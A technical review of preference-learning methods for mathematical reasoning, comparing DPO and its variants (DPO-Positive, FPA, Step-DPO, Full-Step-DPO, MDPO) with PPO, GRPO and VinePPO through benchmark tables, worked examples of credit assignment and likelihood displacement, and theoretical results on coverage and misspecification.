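In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, Yan and colleagues found that the chosen answers first gained probability and then lost it to answers that appeared in no pair. The decline was mildest when the model was initially fairly likely to give both answers in each pair. They tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan 2 models. GPT-4 marked the solutions, and the table shows the share that received full marks, averaged over two test sets.

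| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solution | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Another model's | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solution | Another model's | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs written entirely by the model gave the best results at both 13 and 33 billion parameters, and their rejected answers lost probability most slowly. The results fit the theory well at 13 billion, but at 33 billion, pairs with no answers from the model came second, which the theory does not predict.

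Pairing a dataset solution with the model's own wrong answer produced almost no improvement. Xu and colleagues often used such pairs on APPS, so this result supports the suspicion that the pairs contributed to DPO's failure there.

### When one answer is always right

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified a different weakness, which concerns β. The table extends the earlier calculation of how far apart DPO must move the two answers' log-probability ratios to fit a given preference.

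| Preference for the chosen answer | Margin | Gap in log-probability ratios, β = 0.1 | Gap, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 69 | 13.8 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model in every row except the last. If one answer always wins, no finite margin is large enough, and the best policy gives the losing answer zero probability for any β.

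RLHF avoids this in practice because its reward model never fits the preferences perfectly. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting protects the policy, and that DPO loses this protection.

Oh and colleagues apply the argument to mathematics, where a correct solution is always preferred to an incorrect one. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one avoids the problem because the rewards differ by only 1, which in the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to preferring the correct answer 73% of the time. So with the same β, DPO on pairs in which the correct answer always wins trains towards a more extreme policy than reinforcement learning.

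Oh and colleagues explain that lowering a wrong solution's probability without limit can also make correct solutions less likely, because they share steps with the wrong one. Giving a wrong solution zero probability is not harmful in itself.

This may not be the main cause of DPO's trouble with reasoning. Chat datasets often record a single label for each pair, so even a pair on which people would split 80 to 20 looks completely one-sided. Conflicting labels on similar pairs may restrain DPO in chat, but such conflicts are rare when a program checks the answers. Training also stops long before the margin becomes infinite. At a margin of 6.9, a pair has only a thousandth of the maximum weight in the gradient.

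IPO, the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, sets a finite target for the margin, so the margin doesn't grow without limit. Razin and colleagues still found similar displacement with IPO in their one-token experiments, so displacement can occur without an unlimited margin, although an unlimited margin can make it worse.

### Keeping the chosen answer likely

If falling probabilities cause DPO's poor results, preventing the fall should improve accuracy. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* provides a test, because its loss adds a term for the likelihood of the chosen solution:

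L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|

|y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and α sets the strength of the term and was 1 in the experiments. The starting model was Llama 2 70B Chat, which generated 20 to 30 solutions to each problem. The table compares methods after one round of training. It covers the two mathematics benchmarks and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

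| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

The extra term raised DPO's score by 11.3 points on GSM8K and by 5.3 on MATH, where ordinary DPO had scored slightly below the starting model. On MATH, however, simply imitating the chosen solutions did almost as well. Learning from wrong answers added at most 0.9 points there, compared with 7.9 on GSM8K.

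The measured probabilities only partly support the diagnosis. On GSM8K, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, and the added term raised it. Ordinary DPO still improved accuracy by 6.2 points, however. On MATH, ordinary DPO made the chosen solutions slightly more likely but did not improve accuracy, so displacement cannot explain the failure there.

Further rounds with new pairs raised accuracy to 81.6% on GSM8K and 20.8% on MATH. Two rounds reached 78.0% on GSM8K, while one round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so part of the improvement came from collecting new samples between rounds.

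DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper *Smaug*, acts only when a chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. It subtracts a penalty from the margin in proportion to

max(0, log[π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x)])

With log-probabilities of −39 and −45 in the earlier example, this quantity is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. With −44 and −50, it is 4. The penalty multiplies this by a large constant and so outweighs the margin of 0.4. The policy can no longer reduce the loss by making both answers less likely.

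Oh and colleagues compared both repairs with ordinary DPO on three newer models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The last column shows the average across all three models and both benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 75.1% | 55.5% |
| SFT | 65.9% | 74.4% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 65.6% | 80.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO-Positive | 65.5% | 79.4% | 60.0% |
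| DPO with the likelihood term | 65.1% | 80.3% | 61.3% |

Neither repair made much difference. DPO-Positive did slightly worse than DPO on average, and the likelihood term added only 0.2 points. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw little effect when they added such a term to online DPO. Keeping the chosen answer likely therefore does not always improve results. The large gain with Llama 2 may have depended on that model or on its training pairs, which on GSM8K could include human-written solutions as chosen answers.

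### Weakening the push against wrong answers

Oh and colleagues think both repairs have the wrong target, because they support the correct solution without directly limiting how strongly DPO pushes down the probability of the incorrect one. DPO does push less once it has separated the two solutions, but by then the shared steps may already have lost probability. Their method, future policy approximation (FPA), predicts where training is heading and reduces the push in advance.

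The prediction extends the change training has made so far. If a token's score has fallen from 2 to 1 since the start, extending that change by half gives a predicted score of 0.5. FPA uses the predicted policy only to decide how much weight each answer gets, and still updates the actual policy. In the comparison above, FPA raised DPO's average from 61.1% to 62.3%, and that of SimPER, a related loss that needs no reference model, from 61.9% to 64.5%.

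A later version of the paper examines where the gain comes from by training Qwen3-4B-Base on its own stored solutions, with an offline reinforcement learning loss equivalent to SimPER. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.8% |
| Offline loss alone | 46.3% |
| With half the penalty on wrong answers | 45.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 48.4% |
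| With FPA on wrong answers only | 47.9% |
| With FPA on correct answers only | 18.6% |
| With FPA on both | 51.8% |

Halving the penalty on wrong answers did not help, so the problem was not simply that the penalty was uniformly too strong. FPA's benefit appears to come from varying the weight between answers and over the course of training. Applying FPA only to correct answers made the model collapse, because those answers were losing probability and FPA predicted a further fall and gave them even less weight.

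This method also nearly matched reinforcement learning without generating new answers during training. It reached 73% on MATH500 in about three hours, including the time to create the data. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, took about 17 hours on the same two GPUs to reach a similar score. Training on stored samples can therefore give good results on mathematics, at least up to this level, if the loss handles wrong answers well.

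### Which pairs are worth training on

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, ask which preference pairs are useful at a given moment in training. Let p be the probability, according to the policy's implicit reward, that the chosen answer is the better one. They rate the pair by

(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p) + ε]

The numerator is the square of the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. The denominator is the curvature, or how quickly that weight changes as the model changes, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. A pair with p = 0.1 scores about 9, one with p = 0.5 scores 1, and one with p = 0.9 scores 0.1. The best pairs are "stable confident errors", in which the model firmly prefers the wrong answer.

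On 4,134 pairs of long solutions, the ranking changed greatly during training, with a correlation below 0.5 between steps 50 and 250. Wu and colleagues also found that the pairs their method discards caused sudden jumps in the gradient in 21% of the steps that used them, compared with 5% for the pairs it keeps.

Their selection method re-scores the stored pairs during training and trains only on the best of them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 37.3% on eight mathematics benchmarks over five training runs, compared with 36.1% for training on every pair. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the respective scores were 59.0% and 56.6%, from a single run.

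It is less clear how much of this is due to curvature. When ε is small, the formula reduces to (1 − p)/p, which ranks single pairs in the same order as 1 − p alone. In practice, the method scores the two answers separately, adds the scores and divides by length, so curvature can change the ranking. Leaving curvature out lowered accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.0 to 2.9 points, but these results come from single runs with the smallest model.

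The experiments also used a different loss, noise-contrastive alignment, which scores each answer separately as well as comparing them. They show that choosing pairs based on the model's current errors can help offline training, but they did not measure whether doing so reduces likelihood displacement.

### When a falling probability is harmless

A model's accuracy on a problem is the combined probability of all its correct solutions. Any one stored solution contributes almost nothing to that total. If its log-probability is −40, the model would write it word for word about once in 200 quadrillion attempts. Accuracy could rise even if the stored solution became 55 times less likely, provided that the probability moved to correct solutions with different wording or a different method.

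Something like this must have happened with Llama 2 on GSM8K, where accuracy rose as the chosen solutions became less likely. DPO can also improve performance on programming problems. In the later version of their paper, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct and incorrect programs for problems from APPS and a similar collection. Ordinary DPO raised its score on LiveCodeBench from 11.5% to 22.2%, close to the 23.2% it reached with FPA. The model is much newer than the Code Llama models that DPO made worse, so the results are not directly comparable, but the improvement shows that the DPO loss does not always harm competitive programming.

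Razin and colleagues say it is generally hard to describe which answers gain the lost probability. This is easier in mathematics, because a program can check new answers. Researchers could sample solutions to the training problems at several points during training and count how many were correct, wrong or unreadable. If the chosen solutions became less likely while the share of correct samples held steady or rose, the displacement would be benign.

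Researchers could also track the probability of correct solutions that were not in the training pairs, including some in a different style. If the probability fell only for solutions in the training pairs, that would suggest a change of wording, whereas a fall for all the tracked solutions, along with lower accuracy, would suggest that the model was losing useful steps. Measuring the probability of individual tokens would also help, since a drop at the word "therefore" matters less than one at the result of a multiplication.

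The long training run in the later version of Oh and colleagues' paper comes closest to such a test, although it used their offline loss rather than DPO. Correct and incorrect solutions both lost probability throughout the run, but accuracy on MATH500 dropped sharply only after about 14,000 steps, so displacement can continue for a long time before it noticeably reduces accuracy. With FPA, the correct solutions kept most of their probability and accuracy stayed fairly stable.

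Online DPO can correct harmful displacement, because a wrong answer that gains probability can become the rejected answer in a later pair. With stored pairs, the loss does not depend on which answers outside those pairs gain probability.

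## Tests of whether the missing critic causes the gap

A single wrong step can spoil a solution, but a DPO preference label applies to the whole answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the example of a model that has to find g(4), given that f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. In its second step, the model tries to find f(x) when x = 4, but it needs the x for which f(x) = 4. That step lowers the model's estimated chance of success by 0.6, and the other four steps do not change it.

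If this solution were the rejected answer in a pair, DPO would penalise all five steps equally, whereas an accurate critic would penalise only the second. According to the credit-assignment explanation, this is why DPO trails reinforcement learning on reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) argues along these lines that ordinary DPO may be inadequate for problems with many steps. The explanation also fits DPO's better record on summaries and chat. It assumes that DPO rarely assigns credit as well in practice as it can in theory.

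If the missing critic causes the gap, reinforcement learning should do worse without a critic, and DPO should improve when its training pairs show which step went wrong.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a critic

Lian compared PPO, which has a critic, with GRPO and DAPO, which do not. Lian used each method to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Lian tested the models on four benchmarks that were not part of the training, including MMLU-Pro, a broad set of questions with ten answer choices each.

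| Training | Critic | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.4% | 23.3% | 35.3% | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 50.3% | 25.1% | 36.8% | 27.1% | 34.8% |
| GRPO | No | 50.8% | 24.7% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| DAPO | No | 53.3% | 25.4% | 36.9% | 30.0% | 36.4% |

PPO and GRPO scored nearly the same, and DAPO scored highest. But no method raised the average by more than about three points, so the experiment was a weak test of the differences between them.

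PPO slightly outperformed GRPO in an experiment by Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *AgentArk*, a method for training small models on records of debates between larger ones. Both algorithms used the same process reward model, which scores individual steps. PPO scored higher in six of eight comparisons. It averaged 53.1% to GRPO's 52.6% on GSM8K, and 49.7% to 49.6% on medical exam questions.

Luo and colleagues attribute this small lead to PPO's critic. However, their formula for PPO's advantage contains no critic and only rescales reward scores across several answers, much as GRPO does. They also write elsewhere in the paper that GRPO was more accurate. The result is therefore weak evidence about the critic's effect.

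Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO finished 3.8 points above PPO. None of these comparisons suggests that removing the critic lowers accuracy much.

### How accurate a trained critic is

One reason may be that PPO's critic is not very good. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the critic's predictions while training DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH. They estimated the true chance of success at each step by having the model finish the partial solution 256 times and counting the correct answers.

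Even late in training, only about 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, although it looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70–90% of the variation in values. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorises familiar openings and is less accurate on later steps, which vary more.

The critic did worst at identifying the best next step, which is the job that matters most for credit assignment. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance. A critic can explain much of the variation by recognising easy and hard problems, even if it can't tell a good next step from a bad one.

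PPO's best settings also made limited use of the critic. A parameter called λ controls how PPO blends the critic's later predictions, and Kazemnejad and colleagues got the best results with λ = 1. The advantage of a step is then the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that step. In the five-step solution from the first section, which fails because of a sign error in step 4, a perfect critic would produce these figures:

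| Step | Advantage from step-to-step differences | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2. Finds a useful substitution | +0.35 | −0.25 |
| 3. Carries it out correctly | 0 | −0.60 |
| 4. Makes a sign error | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| 5. States a wrong answer | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With λ = 1, the correct third step gets the same penalty as the sign error. The correct step's penalty cancels out only on average, because 60% of the solutions that reach this point succeed and give the step +0.40. In this setting, even PPO with a perfect critic needs many solutions to identify the faulty step.

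### Better estimates of each step's value

*VinePPO* replaces the critic with extra samples. The current model generates nine continuations from each step of a solution, and the share that succeed is the estimated value of that point. If six of nine succeed when started just before a step and one of nine when started just after it, the step's advantage is −0.56. The model does not train on these continuations.

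Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and MATH with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It beat PPO, GRPO and DPO-Positive in every case, with all the methods trained on the same number of answers per problem. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder benchmark. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's, but the method still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the small model and two-thirds on the large one. On the small model, accuracy rose as they increased the number of continuations from one to three to nine.

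Accurate credit assignment therefore helps, even though an ordinary critic provides little of it. VinePPO's lead over DPO-Positive is harder to interpret because the two runs differed in their training answers as well as in credit assignment. DPO-Positive trained only on answers the starting model had written in advance, while VinePPO trained on new answers generated during the run.

### Why GRPO can work without a critic

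GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but over many answers it still favours the right steps. In the earlier example, a correct answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. After finding the useful substitution, the model succeeds 60% of the time. Solutions that contain the substitution therefore have an average advantage of

0.60 × 0.75 − 0.40 × 0.25 = +0.35

which is exactly what an accurate critic would assign to that step. Solutions that go on to make the sign error succeed only 5% of the time and average −0.20. That is 0.55 below the average for all solutions that reach the same point, which again matches the critic's figure.

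Whole-answer rewards contain the information needed to assign credit, but that information is noisy. A good critic reduces the noise, and so does sampling more answers. GRPO's success is evidence against the missing critic being the only cause of the gap. Like DPO, GRPO has no critic, but it beat iterative DPO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and roughly tied with online DPO.

Offline DPO may still suffer more than GRPO from poor credit assignment. With only a few stored pairs per problem, a useful step may appear only in rejected answers, and training adds no new samples that could show the step is useful. Better step labels could then make up for the shortage of samples.

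### Step-DPO: pairs that isolate the first error

Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues, 2024) supplies step-level feedback through the training pairs. As *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes it, GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in a solution. The correct steps before it become part of the prompt, and the ordinary DPO loss compares the wrong step with a correct replacement. The comparison excludes any later steps.

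In the five-step example, the first three steps would become part of the prompt, so DPO would penalise the sign error without penalising the useful substitution. In the problem about pens, the two compared responses would end with "12 × 8 = 96" and "12 × 8 = 86", so training would no longer lower the probability of the correct next step, adding the five single pens. Step-DPO may therefore reduce likelihood displacement as well as improve credit assignment, so it is hard to tell which produces any gain.

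Using GPT-4 also brings in knowledge that the model being trained may lack. Step-Controlled DPO gets its labels differently, by deliberately introducing errors at chosen steps, according to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). *CPL* (2024) argues that looking only for the first error explores too few possible lines of reasoning, and instead supplements DPO with estimates of each step's advantage.

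### Full-Step-DPO: a weight for every step

Full-Step-DPO keeps whole solutions but gives their steps different weights. Xu, Mao and colleagues first train a network to score each step between 0 and 1. For training data, they sample 32 solutions to each problem and label every step 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. PPO's critic also learns from final outcomes, so the network is close to a critic. Unlike PPO's critic, it does not keep learning as the policy changes.

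If r_i is the score of step i, its weight in the gradient is

chosen solution: exp(γr_i) / Σ_j exp(γr_j)

rejected solution: exp(−γr_i) / Σ_j exp(−γr_j)

Steps therefore count more if they score high in a chosen solution or low in a rejected one. The constant γ sets how much the scores matter, and at 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, the differences in weight are modest. If the network scored the steps of the failed example at 0.25, 0.60, 0.60, 0.05 and 0, the sign error would get 22% of the weight and the useful substitution 17%, so DPO would still penalise the substitution, though a little less.

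The table shows accuracy on MATH followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% / 77.7% | 24.8% / 70.7% | 28.9% / 79.6% | 30.5% / 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6% / 78.5% | 23.4% / 62.3% | 31.8% / 80.1% | 35.0% / 82.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% / 86.4% | 51.7% / 87.3% | 52.9% / 86.6% | 53.2% / 87.9% |
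| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% / 88.3% | 20.0% / 27.3% | 54.9% / 88.4% | 55.4% / 89.3% |

Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy on both MATH and GSM8K for three of the four models. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points on MATH and 0.9 on GSM8K with Step-DPO, and by 1.9 and 2.4 with Full-Step-DPO.

Qwen2's score on GSM8K fell from 88.3% to 27.3% with DPO, which looks like a failed training run. Much of the apparent benefit of step-level feedback comes from avoiding such collapses, and a more carefully tuned DPO run might also have avoided them.

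Full-Step-DPO's smaller lead over Step-DPO has several possible causes. Step-DPO trained on published pairs with GPT-4's labels. For Full-Step-DPO, Xu, Mao and colleagues generated new solutions to the same problems and paired the four highest-scoring correct ones with the four lowest-scoring wrong ones. The weights also add up to 1 within each solution, so solutions with more steps no longer have more total weight. The scores still seem to contribute something, because one model's accuracy fell when γ was very low or very high.

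Xu, Mao and colleagues also tested the models on 385 problems from Chinese university entrance exams and 272 from undergraduate science courses. On average across the four models, Step-DPO lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on the exam problems and 0.9 on the course problems, while Full-Step-DPO raised it by 2.0 and 1.4. With so few problems, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

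### How large the gains from step-level pairs are

Researchers disagree about how much Step-DPO helps. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls its improvements notable. Xu, Mao and colleagues ran the official test script on two models released by Step-DPO's developers and found gains of 1.0 and 1.2 points on MATH, but only 0.1 and 0.2 on GSM8K. They acknowledge that their results may differ from the original paper's and cite other researchers who reported similar trouble.

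*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) also found that Step-DPO had a small effect, raising Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 81.7% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 54.2% to 55.1% on MATH. Ordinary DPO did not collapse in this study. It reached 81.9% and 54.6%, so Step-DPO led it by at most half a point.

Lin's own method, multi-granularity DPO (MDPO), trains on three kinds of pair. Some compare whole solutions. Others compare continuations from the point where the model's error rate starts to rise, which Lin finds by having the model continue from successive partial solutions. The rest correct calculation errors identified by GPT-4. MDPO reached 83.4% on GSM8K and 56.5% on MATH.

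MDPO also replaces the DPO loss with SimPO's, which drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. SimPO alone reached 82.1% and 54.9%, so the step-level pairs may have added about one and a half points, although Lin also included extra problems with harder numbers.

*GPO* (2025) reports a larger effect for a form of DPO that concentrates on critical steps. This form beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points and by 3.8 on average.

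### Finding critical steps from the model's own continuations

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found large gains from step-level feedback in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then fine-tuned DeepSeekMath 7B and Llama 2 7B on them. Further training on the models' own correct solutions helped as much as doubling the number of problems for SFT, while step-level DPO helped as much as multiplying it by eight. Ordinary DPO did not improve on SFT, even after they tuned β.

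An eightfold saving in data looks smaller when expressed as accuracy. In their SFT experiments, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. At those rates, eight times as many problems would cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so a 60% error rate on MATH would fall to 54%.

The method samples eight wrong solutions to each problem. At every step, it samples continuations to estimate the chance that at least one of five attempts from that point would succeed. It then cuts the solution off at the first step where this chance is lowest. The shortened solution is the rejected answer, and a complete correct solution is the chosen one. In the five-step example, the rejected answer would normally end with the sign error. Unlike Step-DPO, this method can find the mistake without a stronger model because it only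 needs to check final answers.

However, the shortened answer still contains the useful substitution, and DPO penalises that substitution unless the chosen solution begins with exactly the same words, so the credit assignment is only approximate. Shortening the rejected answers may also help by reducing likelihood displacement, since Razin and colleagues found that pairs with longer rejected answers tended to cause more of it.

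Other measurements support the role of credit assignment more directly. Setlur and colleagues estimated the chance of success after each step of a solution and found that step-level DPO had raised it throughout, while ordinary DPO had raised it only at irrelevant steps.

Step values can also expose bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice as much. The model correctly concluded that she needs another $5, but it also calculated that she needs 100 × 2 = $200 in total. A single label for the whole solution rewards this step too. Setlur and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer was a solution with the right answer, cut off at such a step, and errors on MATH fell at every dataset size they tried.

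### How step advantages turn DPO into a form of reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues also prove that, with ideal step-level pairs, DPO has the same best policy as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. That method imitates the starting model's solutions but weights each step by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage, so a step counts more if it raises the chance of success and less if it lowers it.

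The proof assumes that the starting model writes two possible next steps after the same partial solution. The label must favour one over the other with probability σ(A₁ − A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are their advantages. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a step in place of an answer and an advantage in place of a reward. The derivation of DPO then carries over, and the best policy is proportional to

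π_ref(step | text so far) · exp(A/β)

Suppose a model makes a sign error 10% of the time at a certain point. Its chance of success is 5% after the error and 66% after the correct step, so the two steps differ in advantage by 0.61. With β = 0.5, the best policy makes the error about 3% of the time.

The pairs in the experiments do not meet the proof's conditions, because the chosen and rejected answers need not share an opening and the labels are more one-sided than the proof assumes. Under the proof's labelling, the correct step in this example would win only 65% of comparisons with the step containing the sign error, since σ(0.61) = 0.65. In actual training data the correct solution nearly always wins, which pushes DPO towards a more extreme policy.

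Estimated advantages can also mislead. If a model often recovers from a bad step, its continuations make the step look harmless, and training may reinforce it. Setlur and colleagues saw a related failure in a toy task that involved finding a path through a star-shaped graph. Step-level DPO improved a model after little or moderate SFT, but not after it had trained long enough to memorise the examples, because the memorised steps already appeared valuable.

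### What step labels leave unexplained

The advantage-weighted method in this proof learns only from the starting model's solutions, so the equivalence concerns credit assignment and does not give DPO the fresh samples that PPO and GRPO use. Step labels, like whole-answer labels, become outdated as the model changes during training.

Step labels also do not fix two weaknesses of DPO listed in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*: it does not explore, and it lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. Step-DPO limits the second effect to a single step, but the correct and incorrect versions of that step may still be similar enough to affect each other.

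It is also unclear how much step-level feedback narrows the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. Full-Step-DPO, MDPO and Setlur and colleagues' method all beat ordinary DPO, but their developers did not train the same starting models with PPO or GRPO for comparison. DPO with process rewards beat PPO on logic problems in the 2024 study described earlier, though PPO may have been working badly there.

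A more informative experiment would train the same starting model with offline and online DPO, each with and without step labels, and with GRPO on the same problems. If step labels helped offline DPO considerably but online DPO very little, poor credit assignment would be a problem mainly when samples are scarce. If they helped both equally, poor credit assignment would be a weakness separate from the scarcity of samples, and GRPO would share it.

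## What the proofs show about DPO and RLHF

The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy assumes that the model can represent that policy, that the preference data cover the answers it might give, and that the data are in effect unlimited. Several groups have proved that when one of these conditions fails, DPO can do worse than RLHF in some cases and better in others, but their theorems don't predict how large the difference will be for a real model.

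### A perfect DPO loss with a bad policy

Xu and colleagues proved (Theorem 4.1) that, if both methods optimise perfectly, every policy that PPO could return also minimises the DPO loss, but other policies minimise it too.

The proof begins with a reward model r that fits the preference data as well as possible. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy for this reward has an implicit reward equal to r, apart from a per-prompt constant that cancels. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is as low as it can be.

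An example with three answers shows that the reverse does not hold. The data contain a single pair, in which A beats B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is lowest whenever b is 0 and a is not, no matter how much probability the policy gives C. PPO can't give C any probability, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

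The example shows which outcomes the DPO loss permits, but not which one training will reach. Suppose each answer had its own adjustable score and the reference model gave C a small probability. Gradient descent on the DPO loss would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Since A and B start out equally likely, A would gain more weight than B lost, so C would become less likely.

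In a neural network, all the answers share the same weights, so C's probability can rise or fall. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but PPO kept them unlikely because its KL penalty applied to them too.

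### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that this example puts no limit on how far DPO can misjudge rewards. The example also treats A's win over B as certain, which would require an infinite difference in reward. They prove that DPO can still fail when true rewards are bounded and DPO's implicit reward is accurate, on average, for answers sampled from the reference model.

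Suppose again that the reference model gives only A and B, and that the implicit reward of each is 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, each answer gets exp(−0.01/0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to C. The KL divergence is then infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity, although the implicit reward is nearly perfect on the data. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty would be finite, but it could still be very large.

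To rule out such failures, Song and colleagues need global coverage, which means that every policy the network can represent gives each answer at most C_glo times its probability under the reference model. DPO then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant multiple of C_glo · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward. Some 100-token answer must have a reference probability of about 10^−470 or less. If the network could learn to write that answer reliably, C_glo would be at least about 10^470, making the bound too large to be useful.

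RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The reason is that RLHF's final policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in learned reward. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R, and so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

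With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 20. This requirement is weaker than global coverage, but it can still be demanding. A policy with a divergence of 20 could give half its probability to an answer that is more than 10^17 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

The guarantee also requires a limit on learned rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same example if the reward model gave C an unlimited score. In practice, developers clip or normalise rewards, and a check that returns 0 or 1 always meets the condition.

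Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on newly generated answers, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than PPO, so Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may not explain the whole gap. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9% before training, 73.6% after DPO and 73.8% after HyPO, so the penalty barely changed mathematical accuracy in that test.

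Data can sometimes teach a model about answers they don't contain. In a toy problem, Song and colleagues described 100 answers by 16 shared features and collected comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely, although it was not among the 50. The preferred answers in the data became less likely, a harmless case of likelihood displacement. Stored solutions may likewise teach a method that works on other problems, if the network represents that method similarly each time.

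### Which model is too limited

Coverage concerns the data, whereas Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, study the limits of the network, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They call a model misspecified if no setting of its weights gives the correct function. The correct function is the true reward for a reward model, and the best policy for that reward, π*, for a policy. The ranking of the methods depends on which model is misspecified.

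| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Adequate | Misspecified | RLHF does at least as well as offline and online DPO, and sometimes better |
| Misspecified | Adequate | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may not |
| Misspecified | Misspecified, with the same limits | RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| Misspecified | Misspecified, with different limits | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

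A small example shows how RLHF can outperform DPO. Answers A and B each have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. Suppose the policy is constrained so that C's score is always halfway between those of A and B. Training that raises A's score relative to C's must then lower B's score relative to C's by the same amount.

The preference data favour A over C and B over C equally strongly. Any change to the policy worsens the fit to one comparison more than it improves the fit to the other, so DPO leaves the policy unchanged. RLHF maximises average reward, so it can lower B's probability and put nearly all the probability on A. With β = 0.1, this raises the objective from 0.67 to 0.89.

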